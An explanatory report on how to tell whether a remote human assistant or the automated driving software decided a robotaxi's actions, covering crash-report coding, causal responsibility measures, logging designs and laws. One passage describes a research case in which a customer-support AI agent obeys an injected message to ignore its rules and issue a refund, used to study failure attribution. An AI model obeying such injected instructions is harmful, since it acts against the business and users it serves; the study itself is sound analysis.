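Electrek also correctly observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This doesn't show how often interventions fail, because an intervention that goes well does not produce a crash report. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff intervene, so the three crashes could represent a large share of interventions or a tiny one.

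### How the crash data record the remote person

Companies report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA under a standing order. Each report has one field for the driver or operator type and another for the automation in use. The entries for Tesla's three crashes differ more than the crashes themselves.

| | July 2025, fence | January 2026, barricade | May 2026, tree stump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote person's role in the narrative | Took control and drove | Took control and drove | "Supported" and "recovered" the car |
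| Speed | 8 mph | About 9 mph | 2 mph |
| Safety monitor mentioned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automation engaged | Filed as an ADS incident | ADS | ADS |
| Operator type | Blank or in-vehicle, according to Electrek | "None", according to Platform Aeronaut | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |

Electrek says that the Houston crash report is the only one of Tesla's 22 ADS incident reports with the remote code, and that the others either leave the field blank or list an operator in the vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the January entry has "None" instead. An empty field and "None" could be the same entry displayed in two ways, but an analyst would read a blank as missing information and "None" as a claim about who was driving.

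NHTSA's definitions allow the January entry to say "ADS" even though a person was driving when the car crashed. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a company reports the highest level of automation engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. An ADS that handed over control 20 seconds before the impact would therefore still count as engaged. The entry is correct unless the teleoperator had been driving for more than 30 seconds, in which time a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph covers about 134 metres. Even if correct, the entry misleadingly suggests that the ADS was driving at the moment of impact.

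"None" is much harder to defend. NHTSA reserves it for crashes in which no individual is responsible for any part of the dynamic driving task, but Tesla wrote in its own narrative that a teleoperator was in control of the car. NHTSA's code for a combination of in-vehicle and remote people seems to fit the January crash best, because a safety monitor was on board.

The "Remote" code is ambiguous because it covers anyone outside the vehicle who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". Someone who steered into a tree stump and someone who only suggested a path would get the same code, so the Houston entry doesn't show whether the operator was driving. The definition also conflicts with the purpose of the field, which is to identify whoever was responsible for operating the car or for part of the driving task. For every crash, a company could enter "Remote" on the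 grounds that its assistants are always capable of assisting, or "None" on the grounds that they never perform the driving task.

Waymo's 2024 report of the San Francisco red-light incident lists the operator type as "None", which shows how coded fields can hide a person's influence. A reader who had only those fields would conclude that software had acted alone. Koopman dates what appears to be the same event to January 2024 and relies on press coverage for the remote worker's role. The entry is arguably correct under Waymo's understanding of remote assistance, since the worker gave an answer and did not drive.

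The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, encountered these problems when it used the data to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to separate remote operation (direct control of the vehicle) from remote assistance, and to define both carefully. It also asked for the level of automation in use immediately before impact, so that researchers could identify crashes in which a person was driving. These changes would have distinguished the January Tesla crash from an ordinary ADS crash. They would help less with the red-light incident, because a company would still have to decide whether to report an assistant who had already finished answering.

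For now, the written narratives are the best public evidence of what a remote person did. IIHS wants NHTSA to keep them, although it says using them to study the whole database is increasingly unsustainable. The narratives also depend on how the company words them, as the Houston report shows.

### When no answer comes in time

Sometimes a vehicle acts before a remote person has responded. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who became trapped underneath it. The car sent an alert to the company's remote operations centre, but began to pull over without waiting for a reply and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet before shutting itself down. Koopman attributes this to the ADS misdiagnosing the crash, and concludes that remote staff had no chance to intervene. He does not discuss when the alert reached a person or what that person could see.

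On this account, the ADS decided to move, under an arbitration rule that let it act before anyone answered. Koopman imagines that the car had instead waited and a remote operator had told it to pull over. He suggests that many people would blame the operator if the operator had ignored signs that the car was dragging someone. The injury and the misdiagnosis could have been the same as in the real crash, but a person would have authorised the movement. So a company's choice about whether the car waits for an answer affects who appears to have decided.

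Waymo's cars followed the opposite rule during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. They waited for remote agents to respond, and the waiting caused the problem. Waymo says cars that had requested confirmation at dark traffic signals stood still while agents worked through the backlog.

If that account is complete, no agent gave a bad answer or told a car to block a street. The company had chosen when cars should ask for help, whether they should wait for a reply, and how many agents would be on duty. Those choices may have been sensible for one dark traffic signal, but they failed when signals were dark across a whole district. If, as Smith speculates, the cars were instead rejecting the agents' recommendations, the software was the immediate cause of the blockage. In either case, an observer would have seen stationary cars but could not have told whether an agent had replied.

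These two cases make it hard to defend a rule that a car should always wait for a person. Waiting would have been much safer for the pedestrian under the Cruise car, but it caused the obstruction in San Francisco's traffic lanes. Whether a car should wait depends on how dangerous it is to stay put, given where it has stopped and what is around or beneath it. The ADS may be unable to judge this danger well, since it often requests help because it cannot interpret the scene.

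### Three patterns in the cases

The cases show three patterns, each calling for different evidence. When a car accepts a wrong answer from a remote agent, as in Austin and apparently at the San Francisco red light, the agent and the software both took part, so an investigator needs to compare what the agent saw with what the ADS had already detected. When control passes to a person, as in at least two of the Tesla crashes, that person is clearly the driver, and the open questions are why the car needed help and whether the operator could see the obstacle. When no timely answer comes, the remote worker may have done nothing, and the main evidence is the company's staffing and its rules for waiting.

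Many incidents fit none of these patterns. The software defect behind Waymo's recall did not depend on a remote person, and in other cases a remote person became involved only after the harm. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child ran out between stopped vehicles, and the car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. In its account, the remote agent became involved only after the impact. A database that recorded only "remote assistance involved" would put this crash in the same category as the Austin violation.

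The known cases are also a poor guide to how common each pattern is. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people happening to see the cars. The Austin violation of 12 January involved no crash, so without the camera and the investigation that followed, the agent's "No" might never have become known outside Waymo.

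## How can one tell whose input made the difference?

The simplest way to tell whether the agent's "No" sent the Austin car past the school bus is to ask what the car would have done without that answer. Lawyers call this the but-for test. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes it as one of the law's fundamental definitions of causation, under which C is a cause of E if E would not have occurred but for C.

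The but-for test fails when the inputs were more than enough to produce the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. The candidate would still have won if any one voter had switched sides, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The test implies that Suzy's throw didn't break the bottle, which is plainly wrong.

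The same problem can arise in remote assistance. If the agent and the ADS both misjudge a school bus, and either mistake alone would have been enough to move the car, then neither made the difference according to the test.

### Measuring how close an input came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's solution uses a structural causal model, a set of variables that each have an equation giving their value in terms of the others. To work out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we set her variable to "no throw", leave the other equations alone and recalculate the other variables.

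An input then counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning some change to the other variables. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if she threw. To avoid counting Billy's throw as well by the same reasoning, the definition also requires the input to produce the outcome even when the events in between keep their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock never hit the bottle and, with that held fixed, could not have broken it.

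An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that input decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1. An input that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. The degrees are not shares of a whole, since those of the six winning voters add up to 6.

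The formula also fits people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes experiments in which the formula predicted how people assign responsibility within groups more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did.

### One school bus, three arbitration rules

Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus that is loading. The remote agent wrongly reports that the way is clear, the ADS's own reading is also "clear", and the car passes the bus. The table gives the degrees of responsibility under three hypothetical arbitration rules.

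| Arbitration rule | If the agent alone had answered correctly | Agent's degree | ADS's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: the car goes only if the agent says "clear" and the ADS does not veto | Car stays | 1 | 1 |
| Either suffices: the car goes if the agent or the ADS says "clear" | Car goes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No waiting: the ADS acts before the answer arrives | Car goes | 0 | 1 if the car would have ignored the late answer |

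When both are needed, either a correct answer from the agent or a veto from the ADS would have kept the car in place, so each is fully responsible. When either suffices, correcting only one mistake doesn't change the outcome. The agent's answer becomes decisive only if the ADS's reading is changed first. That is one change, so k is 1 and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the ADS.

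If the ADS doesn't wait, the agent is in Billy's position. The agent's answer is wrong but arrives too late to affect the car, so the agent is not a cause. If the car would have ignored the late answer, the ADS's degree for passing the bus is 1. If the answer would have made the car pass the bus a few seconds later anyway, the ADS is in Suzy's position and its degree falls to 1/2.

In all three cases, a witness would see the car stop and then pass the bus. A log that recorded the agent's "clear" and the car's departure without exact times would also fit all three. Choosing between these attributions requires knowing the arbitration rule, which public accounts of the Austin incident do not specify. The NTSB lists the agent's reply before the car's departure, which counts against the no-waiting rule, but it gives no clock times.

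Replaying the Austin software twice would help determine whether the agent's answer made the difference. In one replay, the agent answers "Yes" (the bus has active signals), and in the other, nobody answers. If the car stays both times, its departure depended on the agent's "No". If it goes both times, the agent's answer wasn't needed, and checking when the software committed to moving would show whether it had waited for the answer. If the car stays after "Yes" but goes when nobody answers, the agent could have kept the car stopped but did not set it going.

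One fleet may use several rules. Waymo's seems to, since its cars wait for an answer at dark traffic signals but settle most requests without one. There are good reasons for this. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of an interface for remote operators, concludes that the operator should sometimes override the vehicle and the vehicle should sometimes override the operator, for example when the operator's guidance would take the vehicle into a wall. An investigator therefore needs to know which rule applied to the request in question.

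### How much do people contribute on average?

A company or regulator may want to know whether remote staff influence a system's decisions in general. The degree of responsibility is poorly suited to this, because it concerns one event whose facts are all known. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that averages over many decisions:

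Human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the whole system's action, and Y is what the automation contributes, such as its recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the automation's contribution. In the model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the human, so the ratio is the human's unique share in determining the action.

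For example, suppose software recommends "go" for half of all requests and "stay" for the other half. A person makes the final choice and reverses 10% of each. The final actions are still half "go" and half "stay", so H(Z) is 1 bit. The person has a 90% chance of following any given recommendation, so H(Z | Y) is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The person's responsibility is 47%. If they reversed only 1% of recommendations, it would be 8%.

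A low score on this measure is a reason to suspect nominal review, but it doesn't prove it. A reviewer who signed everything without looking would score 0, but so would one who examined every case carefully and always agreed with the software. A person who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the action perfectly. A high score doesn't prove good judgement either, since someone who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%.

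Douer and Meyer use the measure to argue that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that person a meaningful role. They model a person and a machine that both try to tell targets from harmless objects, and assume that the person makes the best possible use of the machine's advice. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling them apart, the person's responsibility falls below 20%, even though the person has the final word. The person's responsibility is higher if the two weigh mistakes very differently, because the person then has reason to distrust the machine's advice.

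People do not always use advice so well. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each saw rectangles and had to reject the ones that seemed to come from a taller, "defective" group. A red or green light showed a machine's classification. The researchers made the task easy or hard by changing how much the two groups' heights overlapped, and every student worked with both an accurate machine and a less accurate one.

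| Student | Machine | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were reasonably good except for less accurate students with an accurate machine. These students overestimated their own ability and deferred to the machine much less than they should have. Their larger contribution made the decisions worse than if they had simply obeyed the light.

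A second experiment, with 30 less accurate students, repeated this result. The model predicted that the students' responsibility would be 12%, but their measured responsibility was 43%. When the researchers reset the accurate machine so that it almost never missed a defect but raised many false alarms, the students relied on it much less, and their measured responsibility rose to 85%.

The students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average ratings followed measured responsibility closely, with a correlation of 0.94. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask remote workers how much influence they have, but it rests on only six averages. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, and remote workers may not get such feedback. The students' ratings seem to have depended more on how good the machine appeared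 than on how much they had actually contributed.

### When one decision leads to another

A single answer rarely settles an outcome, because the software, the agent and other people react to it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic give the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's water and who would have used a second opportunity later if the water were still clean. The victim would have died even without the first poisoning, so the but-for test does not count that poisoning alone as a cause. Something similar could happen in remote assistance. If an agent had correctly reported a school bus's flashing lights, the car might have waited a few seconds and then sent a second request, which another agent might have answered wrongly.

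Considering contingencies solves this problem but creates another. In a second story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Under a later version of Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

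Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the person or machine that took it would have had the same information in the imagined scenario as in the real one. They tested the effect of such corrections in simulations of a card game. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to assign responsibility. The choice of definition can thus greatly change how responsibility is divided, even when everyone agrees on the moves.

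In a later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate the ways one decision affects the outcome. They simulated a hospital in which an AI recommends sepsis treatments and a clinician can override it. In one failed case, they estimated that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step. About 46% of that effect came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and the rest came from the direct change in the patient's condition.

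The researchers used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide the first part between the AI and the clinician. It measures how much the result changes as each participant is added, averaged over every possible order. They suggest that a clinician might reasonably foresee how a treatment would affect the patient but not how the AI would respond. If so, the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. The percentage depends on a simulator in which the researchers could rerun the patient's illness, which no hospital can do with a real patient.

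### Replaying an AI agent's mistakes

Replay is more practical for AI agents, since developers can often run the same model again from the same point. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the most visible step, but it only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

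Shah tests each step by keeping the earlier steps as they were, having the same model make the decision at that step again, and letting the run continue from there. Because the model's choices vary, Shah repeats this many times and compares how often the outcome is bad. Redoing an early, irrelevant step can also change the outcome, because the agent then redoes the important decision that follows. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the last step at which deciding again makes a detectable difference. After that step, the outcome is effectively fixed.

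This approach could miss a mistake that the model makes every time. If the agent always fell for the fraudulent message, redoing its decision would never change the result, so the decision would seem not to matter. The method also lets an investigator force a different action at a given step, which would reveal the mistake, but somebody has to choose that action.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, so fixing either one prevents the failure. Testing them one at a time therefore makes each look fully responsible. Shah uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility between them. In an artificial test, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two planted mistakes and roughly 0 to a step that played no part in the failure. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases, and the demonstrations use imitation tools that cannot spend real money.

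Dividing credit in this way can hide an important difference between systems, as the school bus example shows. If the car stays put by default, the Shapley value gives the agent and the ADS half the credit each, whether both are needed to make it move or either suffices. But one correct answer prevents the violation only when both are needed. Chockler and Halpern's degrees preserve this difference, since each party gets 1 when both are needed and 1/2 when either suffices. An investigator who reports a 50–50 split should therefore also explain what would have happened if each party alone had acted correctly.

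Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, hold responsible the earliest step whose correction would have rescued a failed run, a definition taken from the Who&When benchmark. Shah instead chooses the last step at which the run could still recover. If a planning agent gives a bad instruction and a second agent could have refused it, the first definition may select the instruction and the second the failure to refuse. Both are useful to a developer, who could fix either.

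Many of these methods don't replay the run. Liao and colleagues trace how an error spreads from one step to the next, then ask a language model whether repairing a suspect step would have prevented the failure. Their method located the decisive step more accurately than earlier methods, by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the benchmark's two parts. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also uses a language model to judge the counterfactual from the log. Judging from the log takes fewer resources than replay and is safer when a run involved real payments or messages. But the benchmark's answers are experts' judgements of what would have happened, so a high score means a method agrees with the experts, who could be wrong about a counterfactual nobody tested.

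### What a replay leaves open

Even a faithful replay of the Austin car's software would not reproduce the answer of the person in Michigan. But an investigator could show the same images and prompt to many other trained agents, under the same time pressure, and count how many answer "No". If most did, it would make more sense to fix the screen or the wording than to focus on the individual. If hardly any did, the original agent may have been careless, tired or unlucky, and the experiment could not show which.

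Investigators also cannot determine from records of past behaviour alone what would have happened on one occasion. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic point out that several causal models can fit the same observed behaviour equally well and still imply different counterfactuals. Suppose agents misread one school bus in ten. Every bus might carry a 10% risk of a random slip, or one bus in ten might be almost impossible to read on the screen. The error rate is the same, but a second look would probably have prevented the violation in the first case and would have helped little in the second. Investigators have to make assumptions to choose between such models, and they should state them.

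Software has a milder version of the problem. Shah notes that a hosted language model can give different outputs even when its settings are supposed to remove randomness, so his tool reports how often a replay matches the original actions. Road replays would also need to simulate the other drivers, who might have behaved differently if the Waymo car had stayed where it was.

A model can also leave out the most important decision. In the three-rule example, the arbitration rule is part of the background, so the company that chose it gets no responsibility. Suppose instead that the ADS correctly read the bus's lights as active, but the agent said "clear" and the car went because the rule required only one of them to say "clear". If we add the rule to the model as a variable, the company's choice has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the agent's answer, because changing the rule to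 "both needed" would have kept the car in place.

The same applies to the options on an agent's screen. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding automated vehicles through roadworks, and participants preferred choosing from paths that the system suggested. The simulator always included at least one good path. *Introducing ROADS* raises the question of whether a bad suggestion in real traffic would be a defect in the system or a failure by an operator who should have checked it. The structural test can help with the causal part of that question. If every available path was unsafe, choosing a different one would not have prevented the harm, but adding a safe path or a "stop" button might have.

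Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, include one of these design choices in their framework. They consider systems in which an AI handles the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a person. If a human deciding alone would have avoided a bad outcome, they hold the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible. If the human alone would also have got it wrong, they hold the human responsible when the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the designer responsible when it didn't.

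Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this last assignment doesn't identify whose input changed the outcome, since by assumption asking the human would have made no difference. They justify it as a standard that a responsible AI should meet. That standard determines who should have acted, and it may be sensible because it discourages designers from suppressing requests for help.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because their measure of blame depends on what a person knew or should have known. Neither measure includes intentions or the available alternatives, which matter for moral judgement.

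People's judgments can differ from either number. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants were told about a bank employee whose team had made a harmful mistake with loans. It was unclear who was at fault. Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. People might well assign extra responsibility in the same way to a remote agent whose answer arrived too late to affect what the car did.

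## What must a record contain to show who decided?

A record can show who decided only if an outsider can trace a request from its trigger to the car's final movement and check what information the person and the software each had. Each of the five steps in a decision therefore needs its own entries. For noticing, the record needs the trigger and the ADS's confidence in its own interpretation. For framing, it needs the exact prompt, the images on the person's screen and the age of those images. For answering, it needs the person's identity, role, reply and response time. For authorising, it needs the ADS's acceptance or rejection of the answer, with the reason. For the last step, it needs the command and the version of the software that issued it. Because the car and the agent's workstation are separate machines, sometimes on different continents, their clocks also have to agree.

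### One request, entry by entry

Suppose a driverless car reaches roadworks where a worker holds a sign with "Stop" on one side and "Slow" on the other. The car stops and sends a request to a remote agent, who answers "Slow", and the car sets off. By then the sign reads "Stop", and the worker has to step out of the way. The table shows an invented log of this request.

| Time | Log entry | Question left open without it |
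|---|---|---|
| 14:03:02.1 | ADS stops; it reads the sign as "Slow" with 58% confidence and needs 90% to go alone | Did the car need help, or was the request a precaution? |
| 14:03:02.1 | Plan if no answer comes: stay stopped, send a new request after 20 seconds | Would the car have gone anyway? |
| 14:03:02.3 | ADS sends the prompt "Which side of the sign faces the car?" with the options Stop, Slow and Can't tell | What exactly did the agent answer? |
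| 14:03:03.0 | Software assigns the request to agent 417, a remote assistant certified for road signs | Who answered, and what could they do? |
| 14:03:08.7 | Agent's screen shows its newest image, which the car took at 14:03:08.4 | Was the answer wrong, or only out of date? |
| 14:03:08.9 | Agent answers "Slow", 5.9 seconds after assignment | Did the agent have time to look? |
| 14:03:09.1 | ADS now reads "Stop" with 61% confidence; it accepts the answer because it overrules a person only at 90% or more | Did the software have evidence against the answer? |
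| 14:03:09.3 | ADS commands the car to set off, using software release 8.2 and arbitration rule 14 | Which design moved the car, and can anyone rerun it? |
| Whole log | Car and workstation clocks agree to within 0.02 seconds | In what order did all this happen? |

The car's video shows the worker turning the sign at 14:03:08.6. The newest image on the agent's screen was taken 0.2 seconds earlier, so the agent's answer was correct for that image but out of date. When the ADS checked the answer, it had already begun to read the sign as "Stop", but its arbitration rule required it to defer to the agent. An investigator who had only records of the agent's answer and the car's departure would probably conclude that the agent had misread the sign. Based on the full log, the company should probably change the arbitration rule, and retraining agent 417 would probably not help.

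The car's fallback plan, which is what it would do without an answer, gives a rough result for the but-for test without a replay. The car would have stayed where it was, so the agent's answer made the difference, even though it was not a mistake. Motional's cars already send their agents a proposed plan, so storing the fallback plan with it seems practical.

A small clock error can make a record show events in the wrong order. The agent answered after the worker turned the sign but before the picture of it turning reached the screen. If the workstation's clock ran half a second slow, the record would show the agent answering before the worker turned the sign.

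A system that reports 58% confidence may be right much more or much less than 58% of the time, so an investigator would also want the company's test results for similar signs.

A log like this starts when the car sends a request, so it misses cases where a car is in trouble but never sends one. Catching those cases would require a continuous record of the ADS's confidence. Reviewers could then look for moments when confidence fell and no request followed, though they would still miss cases where the ADS was wrong but its confidence stayed high.

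For each request, the log should also record whether the ADS used the answer, rejected it, received it too late, or resolved the question without it. Otherwise nobody could tell which requests affected the ADS's decisions.

### A general form for provenance records

Investigators may have to combine records from a car, a workstation and an outsourcing firm, each in its own format. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for provenance records, which link an outcome to the inputs, people, software versions and steps that produced it.

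PROV has three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as an image, a prompt or a command. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and it can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the remote worker and the ADS are both agents in PROV.

The roadworks request would look roughly like this:

- The activity "answering" used the prompt and the image from 14:03:08.4, and it generated the answer "Slow".
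- Worker 417 carried out that activity, acting on behalf of an outsourcing firm, which acted on behalf of the robotaxi company.
- The activity "checking" used the answer and the ADS's own reading of the sign, and it generated the command to set off.
- The ADS carried out the check according to arbitration rule 14, which PROV calls a plan.

The "acting on behalf of" link is useful because a plain event log easily leaves it out. It connects the individual who clicked to the companies that organised the work. AI agents need similar links to the users who delegate tasks to them.

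PROV can also trace influence over longer periods. Motional told Senator Markey that path plans reviewed by its staff can become training data for its software. An agent's choice in Las Vegas could therefore shape how other cars behave months later, with no remote person involved. A provenance record could show that a software release derives partly from those choices, but could rarely trace a single manoeuvre to one agent's choice.

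The PROV model does not establish causes. "Checking used the answer" is true even if the ADS would have gone without the answer. Whoever writes the record also chooses what to include, so a company could write a valid PROV record that omits the arbitration rule.

### What the companies keep

In their 2026 letters to Markey, all seven companies said they log remote assistance, but they described different parts of the exchange.

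Aurora's recording starts when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and the company links the session to that specialist's unique user ID. This is a good way to identify the specialist, but the recording starts too late to show how long the truck had already waited or what triggered the request, so the truck's own log has to supply both. Aurora also requires a safety analysis after a crash during an active session. If a truck crashed half a minute after the specialist closed the session, the advice might still have contributed, but the rule as Aurora words it would not clearly apply.

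May Mobility adds all of its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log, which puts the human input and the car's behaviour on one timeline. It does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent after the session ends. The company screen-records whole shifts for training and to improve operations, and those recordings may be the only copy of what an agent saw. The car's stored footage, if there is any, would be a poor substitute because it would not show the delay or lost detail in the picture that reached the agent. It is also unclear whether the logged "proposals" include approvals, since agents sometimes only approve a choice that the vehicle has proposed. If approvals are left out, the log would make the car seem to have acted alone in those cases.

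Waymo says it logs every interaction, audits the logs regularly and documents all remote assistance actions in proprietary databases. It also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a standards and certification organisation. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, examined training and daily operations, and considered whether the work was assistance or remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed AVSC's best practice. An audit like this is good evidence that staff follow procedures. A better test of the records would have been to pick an incident and work out from the logs who had decided what, but Waymo does not claim that the auditors did this.

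More encouragingly, Waymo also writes in its letter that trainees practise on playbacks of real recorded events. If the playbacks reproduce what an agent sees, Waymo can already put the Austin request to other agents.

Tesla logs "all remote actions", and Zoox records all inputs from its staff. Motional logs interactions, and Nuro keeps "detailed logging". Records of actions and inputs show what the person did, but may not show what the person saw. None of the seven companies says that it records why the ADS accepted or rejected an answer, although all of them rely on the ADS's check of those answers as a safeguard. They may well store the reason for their engineers' use, but outsiders can't tell from their letters.

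### What the law requires

Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closest to requiring a log like the invented one. Section 1g, in force since 2021, makes the keeper of a driverless vehicle store 13 kinds of data. They include the software version, the times at which a remote supervisor approved alternative manoeuvres, network measures such as transmission delay, and commands and information sent to the vehicle externally. The duty applies to crashes, near misses, unplanned lane changes or swerves, disruptions of service and, most usefully, interventions by the supervisor, so a wrong answer that led to a traffic violation but no crash should leave a record. The list does not include the images on the supervisor's screen, the wording of the prompt or the reason the vehicle accepted the answer.

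The UN's Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars with someone in the driver's seat. Its data storage system records the software version and events such as switching the automation on or off, a demand that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second. The recorder must keep events in the right order, but it cannot order them against entries from another machine. This matters in the roadworks example, where the worker turned the sign, the agent answered and the ADS accepted within half a second. The list also has no event for a remote person's input, which is reasonable for a car with a driver in it but would be a serious omission for the driverless vehicles covered by the UN's June 2026 regulation.

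California adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that each vehicle has a data recorder. The recorder must capture the ADS's sensor data for every function the ADS controls, for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and store it in a read-only format. Companies must preserve the data for three years, and a commercially available tool must be able to retrieve it.

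This recorder is designed for crashes and would miss much of what matters for attribution. Illegally passing a school bus does not trigger it unless the car hits something. Bad advice that an agent gave 40 seconds before a collision could fall outside the required window. Sensor data shows what the car could detect, but not what an agent told it.

The rule covers collisions in "autonomous mode". The January 2026 draft of the companion testing rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines that mode as one in which the ADS performs the dynamic driving task. Under that definition, the rule might not cover a crash that happened while a remote driver was controlling the vehicle, such as Tesla's collision with a barricade.

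Companies must also give the department photographs and a description of the screens, joysticks and other equipment that their remote staff use. An investigator could use these to judge whether the interface was likely to mislead people, but not to find out what it displayed on a particular day.

The April rules also add a party whose instructions need logging. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). If a car were then involved in an incident while leaving, the record would need to show when the order arrived, what it contained and how the company passed it on.

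The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach. Article 12 says that high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the article does not list particular fields. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and biometric identification. These provisions mostly do not apply to robotaxis, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements for vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval law.

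Article 12(3) sets more specific logging rules for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and which people verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

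This is one of the few laws that require the record to identify the human reviewers. It does not require the record to include what they saw on their screens or how long they took. Two people who each approved a match after one second would satisfy the logging rule, even though their review might be only nominal.

### Truck logs and the hours nobody drove

American trucking has for years kept records that attribute driving to a person. Federal law limits drivers' hours to reduce fatigue. *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes a rule that let drivers work up to 14 hours a day. An electronic logging device in the truck records driving time automatically, so the law depends on assigning each period to the right driver.

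In December 2020, Samsara, which sells fleet-management software, stopped letting drivers and managers edit automatically recorded driving time. They can add a remark explaining why the time should not count against a particular driver. They can also swap periods between two drivers who share a truck, but only if both accept. If somebody drives without logging in, the fleet operator can later suggest who it was, and Samsara sends the suggestion to that driver to accept or reject. Robotaxi operators could add this feature to their logs to give the person named in a record a chance to contest it.

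Driverless trucks create periods of driving that cannot be attributed to anyone on board. In December 2026 Samsara announced a tool that separates autonomous miles from human-driven ones in its logs, according to *Samsara推ELD模式管理工具 支持自动驾驶混编车队* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The tool works with trucks that use systems from Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI. It flags the autonomous segments so that a fleet's safety staff can process them in batches. The log records these segments as autonomous operation, so they do not count toward any driver's permitted hours.

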